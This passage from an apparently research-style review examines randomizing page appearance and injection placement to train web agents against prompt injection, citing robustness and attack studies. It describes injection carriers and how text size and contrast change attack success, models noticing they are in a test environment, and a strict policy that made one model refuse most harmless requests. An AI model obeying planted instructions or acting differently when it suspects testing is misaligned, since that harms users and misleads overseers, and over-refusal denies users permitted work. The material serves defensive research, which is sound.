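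Wide ranges can also make a policy too cautious. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a policy trained on widely different dynamics may prefer actions that are safe across the whole range, even on a robot with ordinary settings. Too much variation can reduce precision in tasks that depend on fast, accurate motion.

Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) systematically compared narrow and wide ranges in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*. They trained policies for 18 simulated control tasks with three common learning algorithms and randomized five physical properties. The table gives the ranges for two of these properties, as multiples of their normal values.

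| Training | Mass | Joint damping | Includes the shifted tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 1 | 1 | No |
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.50 | No |
| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.70 | Partly |
| Broad | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–2.00 | Yes |
| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 | 0.30–3.00 | Yes |

Fifteen test environments used values close to normal, and another 15, the shifted tests, used only values further away, such as masses of 0.70–0.85 or 1.15–1.30 times normal. On the tests close to normal, narrow randomization often beat no randomization, but widening the range further could reduce the gain. On the shifted tests, broad and extensive randomization did not consistently beat narrow or moderate randomization, even though the broad and extensive ranges included the test conditions. In a task where a simulated finger spins an object, narrow randomization did well on the shifted tests even though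 all of them lay outside its range.

A policy can therefore perform poorly even under conditions that its training covered, and in some tasks it can do well slightly beyond the range it has seen. Hamed and colleagues suggest that wider ranges make learning harder and leave less experience for each part of the range. The study used only simulation, and its transfer results come from the best of several training runs, so typical results may be worse.

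The difficulty of training can depend on which values a range covers, as well as on its width. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) reports an experiment with Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Randomizing friction between 0.5 and 1.5 produced a robust policy. With friction between 0.1 and 0.9, a slightly narrower range, the policy did badly even in the conditions it had trained on. The policy had access to the true mass and friction during training, so it is unlikely to have failed because it could not identify its environment. The paper attributes the failure partly to the difficulty of the optimization. It also suggests that a policy can concentrate on the parts of the range where reward is easy to earn, because high scores there can offset failures elsewhere in the average.

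Visual randomization can have the same limit. *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* compared an agent trained with ordinary randomization with one that had an added invariance objective. The ordinary agent learned more slowly when the range of appearances was small. When the range was large, it also had worse final performance. Ignoring appearance would have been the best solution for both ranges, but the ordinary agent had more difficulty learning to do so when appearances varied more.

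For tasks that need precision, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends randomizing only around measured values, within plausible ranges that respect dependencies between properties. It also recommends testing the policy both at the normal settings and at settings held out of training, since a policy can become more robust while getting worse at its ordinary task.

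## What would be randomized on a web page, and what must stay fixed

Unlike a robot simulator, a web page doesn't come with a list of settings to randomize. The people who build a page generator have to decide what the settings are and which ones can vary without changing the right action.

### How a page generator works

In the coffee filter task, the generator would first create the facts and the user's request. The shop sells three brands at certain prices, the account's last order contains one of them, and the user asks for the same again. At this stage the generator would also work out the correct result, which is one new order for that brand with the delivery address unchanged, and write the check that scores the attempt.

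Next, the generator chooses a style (fonts, colours, spacing, button shapes) and a layout (where the menu, the product details, the reviews and the basket go). If the page is to contain an injection, the generator also chooses its text, its position and its carrier (the kind of element that holds it, such as a review, an advert or a pop-up). Finally, a browser renders the page at some window size and zoom level, and software records it in the form the agent receives.

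The generator decides the correct result before it chooses the page's appearance, so changing the font cannot change the result. It also draws each later choice independently, so injections are equally likely in every font. But if the code that inserts injections leaves them in the browser's default font while the rest of the page uses the chosen one, the mismatch reveals nearly every injection, however many fonts the generator has.

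The rendered page needs a separate check that the injection reaches the agent. An agent that doesn't scroll won't see an injection at the bottom of a long page, and an agent that works from screenshots won't see one in a code comment. If the generator scores these attempts as successful resistance, it rewards the agent for ignoring text the agent never received.

### The invariance the agent should learn

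Let u be the user's task, z the facts and controls on the page, s its style and layout, and j the injection, if there is one. The agent receives the task and the page o(z, s, j). The goal is a policy π for which

π(u, o(z, s, j)) = a\*(u, z)

for every s and j, where a\* is the right action. This is the robotics condition, under which a change of texture leaves the correct label alone, with the injection added to the things that should make no difference.

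The "action" here has to mean pressing a particular button, not clicking at a particular point. An agent that works from screenshots replies with coordinates, and these have to change when the layout moves the button. *AutoWebWorld* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) handles this well. It generates each site from a finite-state machine, which is a list of the site's possible states and the actions that lead from one to another. A state consists of the current page and variables such as the search text, the filters and the contents of the cart. The machine includes only variables that affect success or the states the agent can reach later, and it leaves out "UI noise". An action such as "add to cart" refers to a named element, and the software finds that element on the rendered page to work out where to click. The software could therefore turn one correct sequence of actions into clicks for any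 number of styles.

Even with this definition, the equation cannot hold at every step. If an injection is in a pop-up that covers the basket button, the agent has to close the pop-up before clicking the button. The verification function should therefore check the final order and address rather than compare individual actions.

The line between z and j can also be unclear. If the user asked for good filters, the agent should take into account a review saying that the filters tear easily. A dishonest review could steer the purchase in the same way without containing any instruction. Generated pages have an advantage over real ones here, because the author and purpose of each passage are known.

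### Three groups of page properties

The equation suggests a way to sort what a generator can change. Provenance, meaning who wrote a piece of on-screen content, needs its own group.

| Group | Examples | Treatment in the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance variables | Font, zoom level, colour theme, spacing | Draw at random, independently of the task and the injection |
| Properties that carry the task | Prices, stock levels, dates, what each button does | Vary, and work out the right result again each time |
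| Provenance cues | Browser dialogs, site menus, comment boxes, "sponsored" labels | Vary the look, but keep the connection with the author |

The values of properties that a task depends on can change, but their relation to the right result must stay fixed. If the generator changes the prices in a task to buy the cheapest filters, the verification function must accept whichever brand is now cheapest. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated version of this kind of check in DigiWorld, a set of 15 simulated mobile apps from Meta. Each app has about ten sets of data, ten visual themes and ten starting screens, which vary independently and give more than 3.2 million configurations across the apps. Software verifies that each configuration is feasible, that the task's data fit the rest of the app, and that the task is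 not already complete at the start.

The same property can be a nuisance variable in one task and essential to another. Colour is a nuisance variable in an order for coffee filters, but it identifies the right product if the user wants the blue mug. Fonts and zoom levels are nuisance variables only while the text stays legible, because the agent needs to read facts such as the price. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) deliberately includes a difficult script font, Brush Script MT, among the settings of its simulated apps. Such a font can make a screenshot hard to read, but it doesn't change the words in the accessibility tree, so the acceptable range of fonts depends on which of the two the agent receives.

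### Clues about who wrote the text

According to Google, injections can come from malicious sites, from third-party content in an iframe (a frame that displays another page) or from user-generated content such as reviews. An ordinary shop page may contain the shop's instructions, an advert in an iframe and dozens of reviews by strangers, and the browser may display a dialog on top. People tell these apart by conventions, such as the name and stars above a review.

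These conventions are only partly reliable. On a forum, a framed box with a name and a time above it holds a stranger's comment, and the agent should not obey instructions in it. On a bank's website, a similar box may hold a message from the bank asking the user to confirm a payment they requested. If the generator puts only strangers' text in such boxes, the agent can learn to ignore all of them and miss the bank's message.

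Placing legitimate instructions and injections at random across boxes, menus and forms would remove a misleading cue from pages like the bank's, but it would also remove an accurate one from pages like the forum, where the box does show that a stranger wrote the text.

An agent cannot tell from the wording alone whether an instruction is legitimate, because the same sentence can be a normal step in a shop's login form and an injection in a review. If the generator puts both legitimate and injected versions in both places, and nothing else on the page shows who wrote them, the agent can only guess the right action. Randomization has then broken the invariance condition, because it changed a property that the right action depended on.

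A better generator would first choose the author, then a place and markers that author could have on that kind of site. It would randomize only the markers' appearance, such as the colour of the box, the position of the stars or the wording of an advert's label. To match places and markers to authors, engineers need to know how real sites mark their content, much as the robotics teams needed measurements to centre their ranges.

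There is evidence that current models are poor at tracking where text comes from. Chat models receive input divided by role tags, which mark each passage as coming from the user, a tool, the model's own reasoning and so on. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that tags and writing style are perfectly correlated in ordinary conversation data, so a classifier trained on such data could learn either. To separate the two, they wrapped identical web text in each of five tags and trained classifiers, called probes, to recognize the tag from a model's internal activations.

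They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening. The probes identified the model's reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85% with the correct tags, 83% without any tags, and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as user text. The model evidently recognized its reasoning by style, and the tags had little effect. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least confusion about the source of the injection and 70% where they measured the most.

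Tags give even less help within a web page, because the whole page normally arrives as the output of one tool. The shop's form and the stranger's review have the same tag, so the agent has to tell them apart by what is on the page. Borrowing from how Ye and colleagues built their probes, a generator might teach this by putting the same sentence in different places, with a different author and therefore a different right response in each. Their experiments measured existing models and did not test such training.

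### Why the pages need harmless instructions

An agent could satisfy half of the equation by ignoring all page text. No injection would affect it, but its failures would be obvious because it could not find the price or the basket button. An agent that reads the page but ignores every instruction on it is harder to detect. If every instruction in training is an injection, this agent completes all its tasks with an attack success rate of zero. It will get stuck on real sites where it has to follow an instruction, such as entering a code.

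Harmless instructions therefore work like the distractor objects in Tobin and colleagues' table-top experiment, where a detector trained without distractors did much worse in cluttered scenes. The comparison is inexact because the detector never had to locate a distractor, whereas the agent must follow some page instructions. A generator needs to include instructions the task depends on, such as "enter the code below", and others the agent can safely skip, such as an invitation to download the shop's app.

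*CARI* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents, shows what can happen without this balance. It paired each malicious request with a harmless one that asked for a similar engineering task and also reached the agent through a failing software test. The table compares the effects of a general warning in the prompt and a stricter policy written with the attack in mind.

| Model and prompt | Attack success rate | Harmless requests completed |
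|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, general warning | 94.7% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, strict policy | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general warning | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, strict policy | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The strict policy greatly reduces successful attacks on both models. But GPT-5.4-mini completed only about a fifth of the harmless requests under it, so much of its apparent resistance came from refusing most requests. These results come from prompting, and training might achieve a better balance, but a reward that counts only resisted attacks would also favour refusing too much. *CausalArmor* (2026) describes a similar "over-defense dilemma" in protective software. Defences that bring attack success close to zero often run compute-heavy checks on everything, which slows the agent and makes it less useful.

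### How much variety 10,000 pages contain

A generator with 20 fonts, 5 zoom levels, 30 layouts, 12 positions for a planted passage and 8 kinds of carrier would have 20 × 5 × 30 × 12 × 8 = 288,000 possible combinations. Training on 10,000 pages with independent random settings would cover at most 3.5% of them.

Individual settings are still covered very well. Suppose also that every page contains one planted passage, and that a coin toss decides whether it is an injection or a harmless instruction. The last column of the table shows how well a program would score at labeling the training pages if it knew only the settings in that row. For each value or combination, the program picks whichever kind of passage was more common in training. Guessing would score 50%.

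| Settings considered | Combinations | Average pages for each | Combinations never seen | Correct labels on training pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Font | 20 | 500 | 0% | 52% |
| Font, position | 240 | 42 | 0% | 56% |
| Font, position, carrier | 1,920 | 5.2 | 0.5% | 67% |
| Font, position, layout | 7,200 | 1.4 | 25% | 80% |
| All five | 288,000 | 0.03 | 97% | 99% |

Each font appears on about 500 pages, and roughly half of those pages contain an injection, with only small chance differences between fonts. A policy that judged passages by font would therefore gain almost nothing in training. The same is nearly true for pairs of settings, so 10,000 pages are enough to make fonts, positions and most pairs useless as shortcuts.

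The argument fails for whole combinations of settings. Almost every combination in training appears only once, so it identifies its page. A program that memorized all the combinations would label 99% of the training pages correctly, but only half of new pages. A neural network may well learn the general rule instead of memorizing, but randomizing the settings doesn't guarantee that.

Memorization is a practical concern for computer-use agents. D'Oro and colleagues recorded a frontier model's successful action sequences and replayed them with a script that took no input from the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks that always start from the same state, the script succeeded in 71.1% of cases and the model in 70.6%. On DigiWorld, which varies the data, themes and starting screens, the script succeeded in 6.9% and the model in 45.7%.

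Engineers can remove the accidental correlations by generating pages in pairs with the same settings, one containing an injection and the other a harmless instruction. Each combination of settings in training would then appear equally often with an injection and with a harmless instruction, so even the program given all five settings would score 50%.

Pairs do not help with combinations that never appear. For example, a font may be illegible only at the smallest zoom level in a narrow layout where the reviewer's name wraps onto the shop's own form. If the agent fails only on that combination, 10,000 random pages will probably not include it, and engineers would have to search for it deliberately.

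Some of the 288,000 combinations will also make no sense, such as a customer review inside the site's main menu. The generator should discard these, but discarding pages can create a new shortcut. If it rejects pages where a pop-up with an injection covers the basket button, and this happens mostly at high zoom, injections will be more common at low zoom in the pages that remain. Discarding both pages of a pair prevents this.

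### What existing generators can vary

Most test environments vary much less than this hypothetical generator. D'Oro and colleagues rated ten earlier benchmarks on whether they varied several properties independently. Five did not, four did so partly, and only OpenApps did so fully. In OpenApps, which Ullrich and colleagues built, editable files set the appearance and content of six apps, including a calendar, a shop and a messenger. The ready-made options include a dark theme, long descriptions, German text and adversarial text. Researchers can therefore change the style and the adversarial text separately, as the invariance condition requires.

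*INFINITEWEB* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates whole websites for training. It starts from a short description, such as "online bookstore website", and an image of a real page, both taken from Common Crawl. A language model writes tasks for the site, then specifies the data and functions that all its pages will share. The system writes the site's logic and repairs it until the tests for those tasks pass. It also builds pages that match the colours, fonts, spacing and button styles in the image, and writes programs that give the agent partial credit for completing some of a task's steps. Each site costs about $1.93 and takes around 20 minutes to generate.

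Training on 600 of these tasks raised the success rate of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small computer-use model, from 23.0% to 28.7% on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites, and from 24.5% to 31.4% on OSWorld. Skills learned on generated pages can evidently transfer to real ones, but we can't tell from these results how much the visual variety helped, because the new tasks also gave the model more practice. Taking a whole style from one image keeps the designs plausible, but it ties each font to the colours and spacing of the same page, so these settings don't vary independently.

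Wu and colleagues used their finite-state machines to build 29 sites, with the name of a real site guiding the style of each. A program searched each machine for sequences of actions that reached a goal, then replayed them on the site to check that they worked. This produced 11,663 verified examples at about four cents each. After training on roughly 16,000 steps from these examples, a seven-billion-parameter model completed 27.4% of tasks on nine real sites, up from 5.6%. Both projects aimed to make agents more competent, so their results are evidence that agents can learn ordinary tasks from simulated pages. They leave open whether agents can also learn to resist injections this way.

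In November 2026, Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* described a system that plants injections in generated websites. Chrome's security engineers use its thousands of simulated sites to test the browser's own agent. A person specifies what a user might do, one AI agent writes the site's requirements, another builds the site, and several more check it for faults such as broken forms or incorrect accessibility labels. The engineers can add an injection at any step of a task, as text, in an image, in an accessibility label or in the result of a tool the page offers the agent. According to Mediasat's *Google built an isolated internet to test Chrome’s AI agents* (2026), the automated system produces more than 1,000 attack variants a day for each engineer, compared with a few dozen by hand.

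Google found that an artificial web address, or a site that seemed static or half-finished, could make a model suspect that it was being tested. Its engineers therefore let the agent request a real address, such as YouTube's, while software inside the isolated environment intercepts the request and returns the simulated page. The browser accepts this page because the engineers have installed their own security certificate in the browser.

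Each attack also left a trace in the address, because the engineers originally selected it with an extra parameter there. Mediasat reports that models often noticed this parameter. The engineers moved the attack's identifier to a request header, a part of the browser's message to the server that does not appear in the address.

Google was concerned about the accuracy of its tests, but both clues would also be harmful in training. If a parameter appears only on attacked pages, an agent could learn to be careful only when it sees that parameter. If all the pages share an artificial domain, the domain distinguishes training from the real web, so the agent could learn to resist injections only on that domain. Adding more fonts and layouts would not remove either clue. Randomizing the addresses would be a poor remedy, because an agent needs to learn to rely on the address, which is one of the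 few cues about a page's origin that the browser controls rather than the page.

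## Does randomizing fonts, zoom and layout make agents more robust?

The case for randomizing appearance is that agents make mistakes when a page looks different and that training on randomly altered pages prevents those mistakes. Several experiments support the first claim. Fewer have tested the second, and their results disagree. Most of these experiments measure how well agents do ordinary tasks, so they provide only indirect evidence about injections.

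### Finding the right element on an altered page

To click "Add to basket", an agent must first locate the button in the screenshot, a skill researchers call grounding. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested grounding with domain randomization, a technique borrowed from robotics. They took 390 steps from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on real websites, and rendered four versions of the page for each step: one unmodified, one with a random design theme and shuffled buttons, one at 70% zoom, and one with text shrunk by a fifth. They checked every version by hand to make sure the target was still visible and unambiguous.

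The team also wrote two instructions for each step. A direct instruction names the target ("click on the 'Submit' button"), and a relational one describes its position ("click on the button above 'Email'"). They tested both on three related seven-billion-parameter models, with and without written reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL is the base model, UI-TARS-1.5 is that model trained further on about 50 billion tokens of interface data, and GTA1 is UI-TARS-1.5 trained further with reinforcement learning. These combinations gave 12 comparisons between each alteration and the unmodified pages, or 4,680 pairs of predictions.

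Let n be the number of pairs, b the number of predictions that were right on the original page and wrong on the altered one, and c the number that went from wrong to right. Wang and colleagues use two measures:

net loss = (b − c) / n

flip rate = (b + c) / n

The net loss is the fall in accuracy, and the flip rate is the share of predictions that switched between right and wrong. If an alteration turns 80 of 1,000 predictions from right to wrong and another 80 from wrong to right, the net loss is zero and the flip rate is 16%. The table adds up the results of the 12 comparisons.

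| Alteration | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Flip rate | Net loss (points) | Significant comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 | 9 of 12 |
| New style and button order | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 | 1 of 12 |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 | 0 of 12 |

Only zooming consistently hurt performance. Wang and colleagues noticed that models sometimes clicked where the target would have been at normal zoom, which suggests that they had memorized typical positions, the kind of shortcut that randomization is meant to prevent.

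The new styles hardly changed average accuracy, but they changed the outcome of about one prediction in seven. A developer who tests an agent on one design would get a fair estimate of its average accuracy but a poor idea of which buttons it will miss after a redesign. The new styles may not have caused all of these changes, if a model's answer to the same screenshot varies between runs. The paper lists UI-TARS-1.5 twice, with scores of 63.0% and 63.3% on the unmodified pages, so differences of a few tenths of a point are probably noise.

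Changing the instruction reduced accuracy far more than changing the page. On unmodified pages, UI-TARS-1.5 found 91.0% of the targets with direct instructions and 35.0% with relational ones, such as "the button above 'Email'". The other two models' accuracy fell by 27 and 42 percentage points. This weakness could matter for security, although Wang and colleagues did not make that connection. People often recognize a stranger's comment by the name and stars above it, and an agent that has trouble with relational instructions may also have trouble working out which text a name belongs to, whatever the font.

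The three models are small and derive from the same earlier model, and the team did not test the large commercial agents. Some of the random styles also don't resemble anything on the real web.

### Completing tasks and choosing between items

A missed click doesn't always ruin a task, since the agent may notice and try again. Ullrich and colleagues used their simulated apps to measure performance on whole tasks. They ran seven agents more than 10,000 times on 15 simple tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list, using versions of the apps that differed in appearance or content.

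The average success rate of Kimi-VL, a small open model, ranged from 63% in one version of the apps to 4% in another. It did worst when the apps were in German or contained adversarial descriptions, which are changes to content rather than to fonts or colours. Larger models also varied by version. When the task was to send a message, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded between 20% and 75% of the time, and GPT-4o between 0% and 42%.

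Appearance most clearly affected UI-TARS, which works from screenshots alone. It did worse with a dark theme and got stuck repeating actions nearly twice as often. A higher screen resolution helped it in many versions of the apps but significantly reduced its success in the dark one. Testing the theme and the resolution separately would have missed this, which is a reason for a page generator to combine settings at random. The dark theme did not affect the other agents in the same way, so a developer can't assume that settings that lower one model's success will do the same to another's.

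Some of the variation may come from the test itself. D'Oro and colleagues point out that OpenApps generates its tasks from templates without a separate automated check that each one is sound. The apps are also simpler than commercial products.

Qwen2.5-VL opened an app irrelevant to the task in 40–45% of cases when given adversarial descriptions, which included a banner claiming that the task was already complete, compared with 3% normally. Long, harmless descriptions had about the same effect, so the model seems to have lost track of its task among the extra text rather than obeyed an injected instruction.

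Appearance can also influence which option an agent picks when several are acceptable. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and the news site NPR. On each page they changed the look or position of one item, without changing its text or function, and recorded how often four agents clicked it. They tried 48 variants with 50 attempts each.

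A coloured background raised the item's click rate by 11.7 percentage points on average. OpenAI's computer-use agent chose the item 36.4% of the time on the original pages, 49.6% with an orange background and 5.5% when the item was in a sidebar. Larger items got more clicks. Blurring the whole item, including its text, usually reduced clicks, but blurring only the picture had little effect.

Typefaces and text colours had no consistent effect across the four agents, although individual agents reacted to some of them. UI-TARS chose the item 25.6% of the time on the original pages and 36.9% when the item's text was in Courier. A page generator should therefore vary fonts even though their average effect is small, but these results suggest that it should vary contrast, size and position more. The tasks had no single right answer, so a changed choice is not an error in the way that missing a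 button is, but a user who asks for a good hotel would not want an orange background to determine which one the agent picks.

### Training on altered pages

In robotics, training detectors on random textures made them ignore colour. Wang and colleagues tried the equivalent by training UI-TARS-1.5 on altered pages from the training part of Mind2Web. They made three sets of 6,500 examples each, one with new styles, one with zoomed pages and smaller text, and one with all the alterations together. A larger set of about 25,000 examples combined all the alterations with unmodified pages. For comparison, they trained the model on 25,000 real examples from five existing datasets.

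They fine-tuned the model on correct answers using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an inexpensive method that keeps each original weight matrix W and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

The team used rank 8, so B has eight columns and A has eight rows. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, the correction contains 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. In total, training could adjust 0.042% of the model's parameters.

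| Training examples | Accuracy on unmodified pages | Loss from zoom, direct instructions (points) | Loss from zoom, relational instructions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 6,500, new styles | 63.1% | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| 6,500, zoom and smaller text | 63.1% | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 6,500, all alterations | 63.1% | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 25,000, all alterations, one pass | 62.9% | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| 25,000, all alterations, three passes | 61.4% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
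| 25,000, real data, one pass | 62.9% | 5.8 | 5.4 |

None of the training made the model more robust. The zoom result is especially discouraging because the model lost between five and six points even though the training pages used the same 70% zoom as the test.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more data made the model worse, but repetition may have done more harm than the additional pages. The clearest decline is in the run that went through the 25,000 examples three times, while a single pass through a set of that size left accuracy within half a point of the original model. Wang and colleagues also write that the randomized data caused larger losses on the alterations it contained, while the real data did equal harm everywhere. In the one-pass runs, however, the losses from zoom, new styles and smaller text are nearly the same after training on either kind of data.

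The team blames the training recipe rather than the data. They think such a small correction has too little capacity to learn a new invariance and instead fits superficial features of the altered pages. They add that training a model to reproduce the right coordinates doesn't directly teach it how elements relate to one another. Their main evidence is that training on the real data also failed, which a fault in the altered pages would not explain.

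That failure also limits what the experiment can show about randomization. If this recipe could not improve the model with any data, it was unlikely to reveal a benefit from random appearance. The team tried no other rank and no reinforcement learning, so they have not shown that a different recipe would work. Training may instead have failed because 25,000 examples add little to a model that has already seen more than 18 million labelled interface elements. But the same model improved on live websites after training on only 600 tasks from the INFINITEWEB generator.

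The variation was also narrower than in the robotics experiments. The generator drew styles at random from a list of themes, but it always set zoom to 70% and shrank text by the same rule, which amounts to adding a second fixed setting. A closer equivalent of domain randomization would draw the zoom level from a range, so that no memorized position worked on more than a few pages.

### Training tool-use agents on altered inputs

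Randomization gave better results in an experiment with agents that do not use screens. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, studied agents that use software tools by writing a function's name and arguments, such as a request for the balance of a particular bank account. They collected 199 tasks from five existing tests and altered them in 22 ways, based on faults reported in real agent software or in published studies. The alterations fall into four groups:

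- **Reworded text:** the user's request contains typos, or someone has paraphrased the request or a tool's description.
- **Extra tools:** the list contains a second tool with the same name or a similar function.
- **Misleading details:** names or descriptions give a false impression of a tool's cost or speed.
- **Failed calls:** the agent's first call returns an error, such as a timeout, and the agent has to try again.

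Across 21 models, reworded text reduced accuracy by less than five points. Misleading details reduced it by about 40 points, and failed calls reduced it by about 30. Larger models were not reliably more robust.

Zhou and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion parameters. For each task, the model wrote four answers, and a program scored the tool names and arguments. They followed a published recipe called ToolRL but replaced its clean examples with altered ones, drawn evenly from 16 types of alteration. One agent trained on 3,905 altered examples, and another on about 2,000 altered and 2,000 clean ones. They left failed tool calls out of the training data because these happen while a tool is running, and the training examples were fixed in advance. Results on failed calls therefore show whether robustness extends to a kind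 of problem the agent never saw in training.

The table gives each agent's accuracy. The agent trained on clean examples is the one that ToolRL's developers released.

| Training | Clean tasks | Reworded text | Extra tools | Misleading details | Failed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.8% | 59.4% | 41.3% | 16.2% | 37.1% |
| Clean examples | 63.8% | 61.8% | 49.5% | 18.8% | 32.3% |
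| Half altered | 65.8% | 60.9% | 50.6% | 29.5% | 42.6% |
| All altered | 64.3% | 63.4% | 49.6% | 31.2% | 41.2% |

Training on altered examples raised accuracy on tasks with misleading details from 18.8% to 31.2% without reducing accuracy on clean tasks. It did not change accuracy on tasks with extra tools. Across all altered tasks, accuracy rose from 40.4% to 46.3%, comparable to that of some open models with 14 billion parameters.

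The improvement with failed calls is the most interesting because the training examples contained no failed calls. Zhou and colleagues found that the agent trained only on altered examples was more persistent after an error. About 380 times, the agent trained on clean examples responded to an error by writing that the tool seemed to have failed, without making a second call. The agent trained only on altered examples did this about 240 times, but it made slightly more wrong second calls.

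They calculate that randomization closed about 27% of the accuracy gap between clean tasks and tasks with failed calls. That figure is relative to the agent trained on clean examples, which had become worse than the original model at recovering from errors. Compared with the original model, accuracy with failed calls rose only from 37.1% to 41.2%, so part of the benefit of randomization was preventing the damage caused by training on clean examples alone.

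A second test of transfer left misleading details out of the training. An agent trained only on reworded text and extra tools reached 23.0% accuracy on misleading details, compared with 18.8% for the agent trained on clean examples. Adding misleading details to a training set of the same size raised accuracy to 30.3%. Roughly a third of the improvement therefore came from training on other kinds of alteration, and the rest required training on misleading details. Tobin and colleagues' detectors likewise needed distractors in training.

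Some of the gain on misleading details may come from how the test decides which answers are correct. In one published example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil. The altered task adds a tool with an abbreviated name and counts it as the only right answer, although the original tool for finding capitals is still on the list. Training on many examples like this could teach an agent to read descriptions more carefully, but it could also teach it the test's conventions.

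### Why the two training experiments disagree

The learning method is an obvious possible explanation. Wang and colleagues trained their model to reproduce given answers, while Zhou and colleagues let theirs try several answers and rewarded the better ones. Zhou and colleagues also tested a version of the same three-billion-parameter model trained on given answers to clean tasks. When calls failed, its accuracy was about 2%, compared with 32.3% for the agent trained by reinforcement learning on clean examples. With misleading details, the two lost 44 and 45 points. The learning method therefore made a large difference to recovery from errors, but performance with misleading details improved only when the training examples changed.

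GTA1, the model in the grounding experiment that was trained with reinforcement learning, fits this pattern. It found 65.8% of targets from relational instructions, far more than UI-TARS-1.5, the model it was built on. Yet the 70% zoom still lowered its accuracy on those instructions by 7.9 points. Rewarding correct clicks evidently improved its spatial skills but left it sensitive to scale.

The experiments also differed in how much of the model the training could change. Zhou and colleagues list no low-rank adapter among their settings, so they probably updated all the weights. Their general model had little specialized training in using tools, and the alterations greatly reduced its performance, leaving plenty of room for improvement. In the grounding experiment, a heavily specialized model lost five or six points from zoom and less from the other changes.

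In Zhou and colleagues' test, typos and paraphrases are the closest equivalent to a change of typeface, because they change the spelling or wording but not the right answer. Training on them brought almost no measurable benefit, since the models already handled them well. The large gains came from training on alterations that required an agent to compare descriptions or try again after an error. The tool-use experiment is therefore weak evidence for randomizing fonts, and somewhat better evidence for randomizing the parts of a page that an agent must compare when deciding what to trust.

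The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause. A direct test would train copies of one model in four runs, combining either fixed or randomized pages with either supervised answers or reinforcement learning. Doing all four runs twice, once training only a small adapter and once training all the weights, would separate the effects of the data, the learning method and the number of trained weights.

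### Appearance and attack success

Neither training experiment measured resistance to injections. Zhou and colleagues mention injections in tool results only as a possible addition to their test. An agent could find every button at any zoom level and still obey instructions planted in a review, so better task performance on altered pages doesn't show that attacks succeed less often.

Some attack studies vary the appearance of an injection, but they test existing models and don't train any. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) studies injections in images. At the default text size, an attack succeeded in 47% of attempts against both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The rates fell to 7% and 5% respectively with very small text, and to zero when the text was almost the same colour as its background. Gemini 3.1 Pro was less sensitive to text size, with rates between 65% and 88%.

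A smaller experiment in *EVA* (2025), another attack study, seems to suggest the opposite. It used 100 tasks and two older models, and varied the size, horizontal position and text colour of the injected content while keeping the wording the same. *EVA* concludes that appearance matters little once the content is visible, and that the wording decides whether an attack works. The experiment cannot support the claim about wording, because it did not vary the wording. The claim about appearance is compatible with *Repeat-After-Me*, because even the smallest panel in *EVA* was 300 by 150 pixels, which an agent could probably read. In both studies, appearance may affect attacks mainly by determining whether the model can read the text.

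If randomizing fonts and zoom makes an agent better at reading small or faint text, the agent will also read more prompt injections. Unless the same training teaches it to refuse them, attacks could succeed more often. The randomized pages therefore need to contain injections, and the reward needs to depend on how the agent responds to them.

Legibility also complicates the measurement, because an agent that ignores an injection in tiny grey text may not have seen it. Similarly, some models tested by Khodayari and colleagues avoided injections only because they failed on the longer input. In the same tests, some models warned about an injection and then followed it, so recognizing an attack was not enough to resist it.

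Developers could check whether an agent can read an injection by putting a harmless fact in the same place, with the same font, size and contrast, and asking the agent to report it. If the agent can't, its failure to follow an injection there isn't evidence of resistance. Comparing attack success only on pages that pass this check would show whether the agent had learned to refuse injections from training on randomized pages, or whether randomization had only changed how many it could read.

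## Does randomizing the position of the injection remove shortcuts?

A model that sees every injection in the same place during training can learn to distrust any text in that place instead of learning to recognize injected instructions. Randomizing the position can remove that shortcut. In the best-documented case, it restored the usefulness that an earlier form of security training had destroyed, but it did little to reduce the success rate of attacks. Most of the evidence comes from blocks of text with a start and an end, which are much simpler than web pages.

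### Training with every injection at the end

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) trained language models to follow the user's instruction and ignore any instruction in the accompanying data. Every training example had a second, unrelated instruction added at the end of the data. The paper then tested one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on SEP, a benchmark of about 9,100 samples, each with a different injected instruction. It put the injection at the start, in the middle or at the end of the data, and GPT-4-Turbo judged whether the attack had succeeded.

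| Injection position | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, StruQ | Attack success, SecAlign | Reduction by SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 54.7% | 2.1% | 11.0% | 80% |
| Middle | 39.5% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 91% |
| End | 64.0% | 0.1% | 6.5% | 90% |

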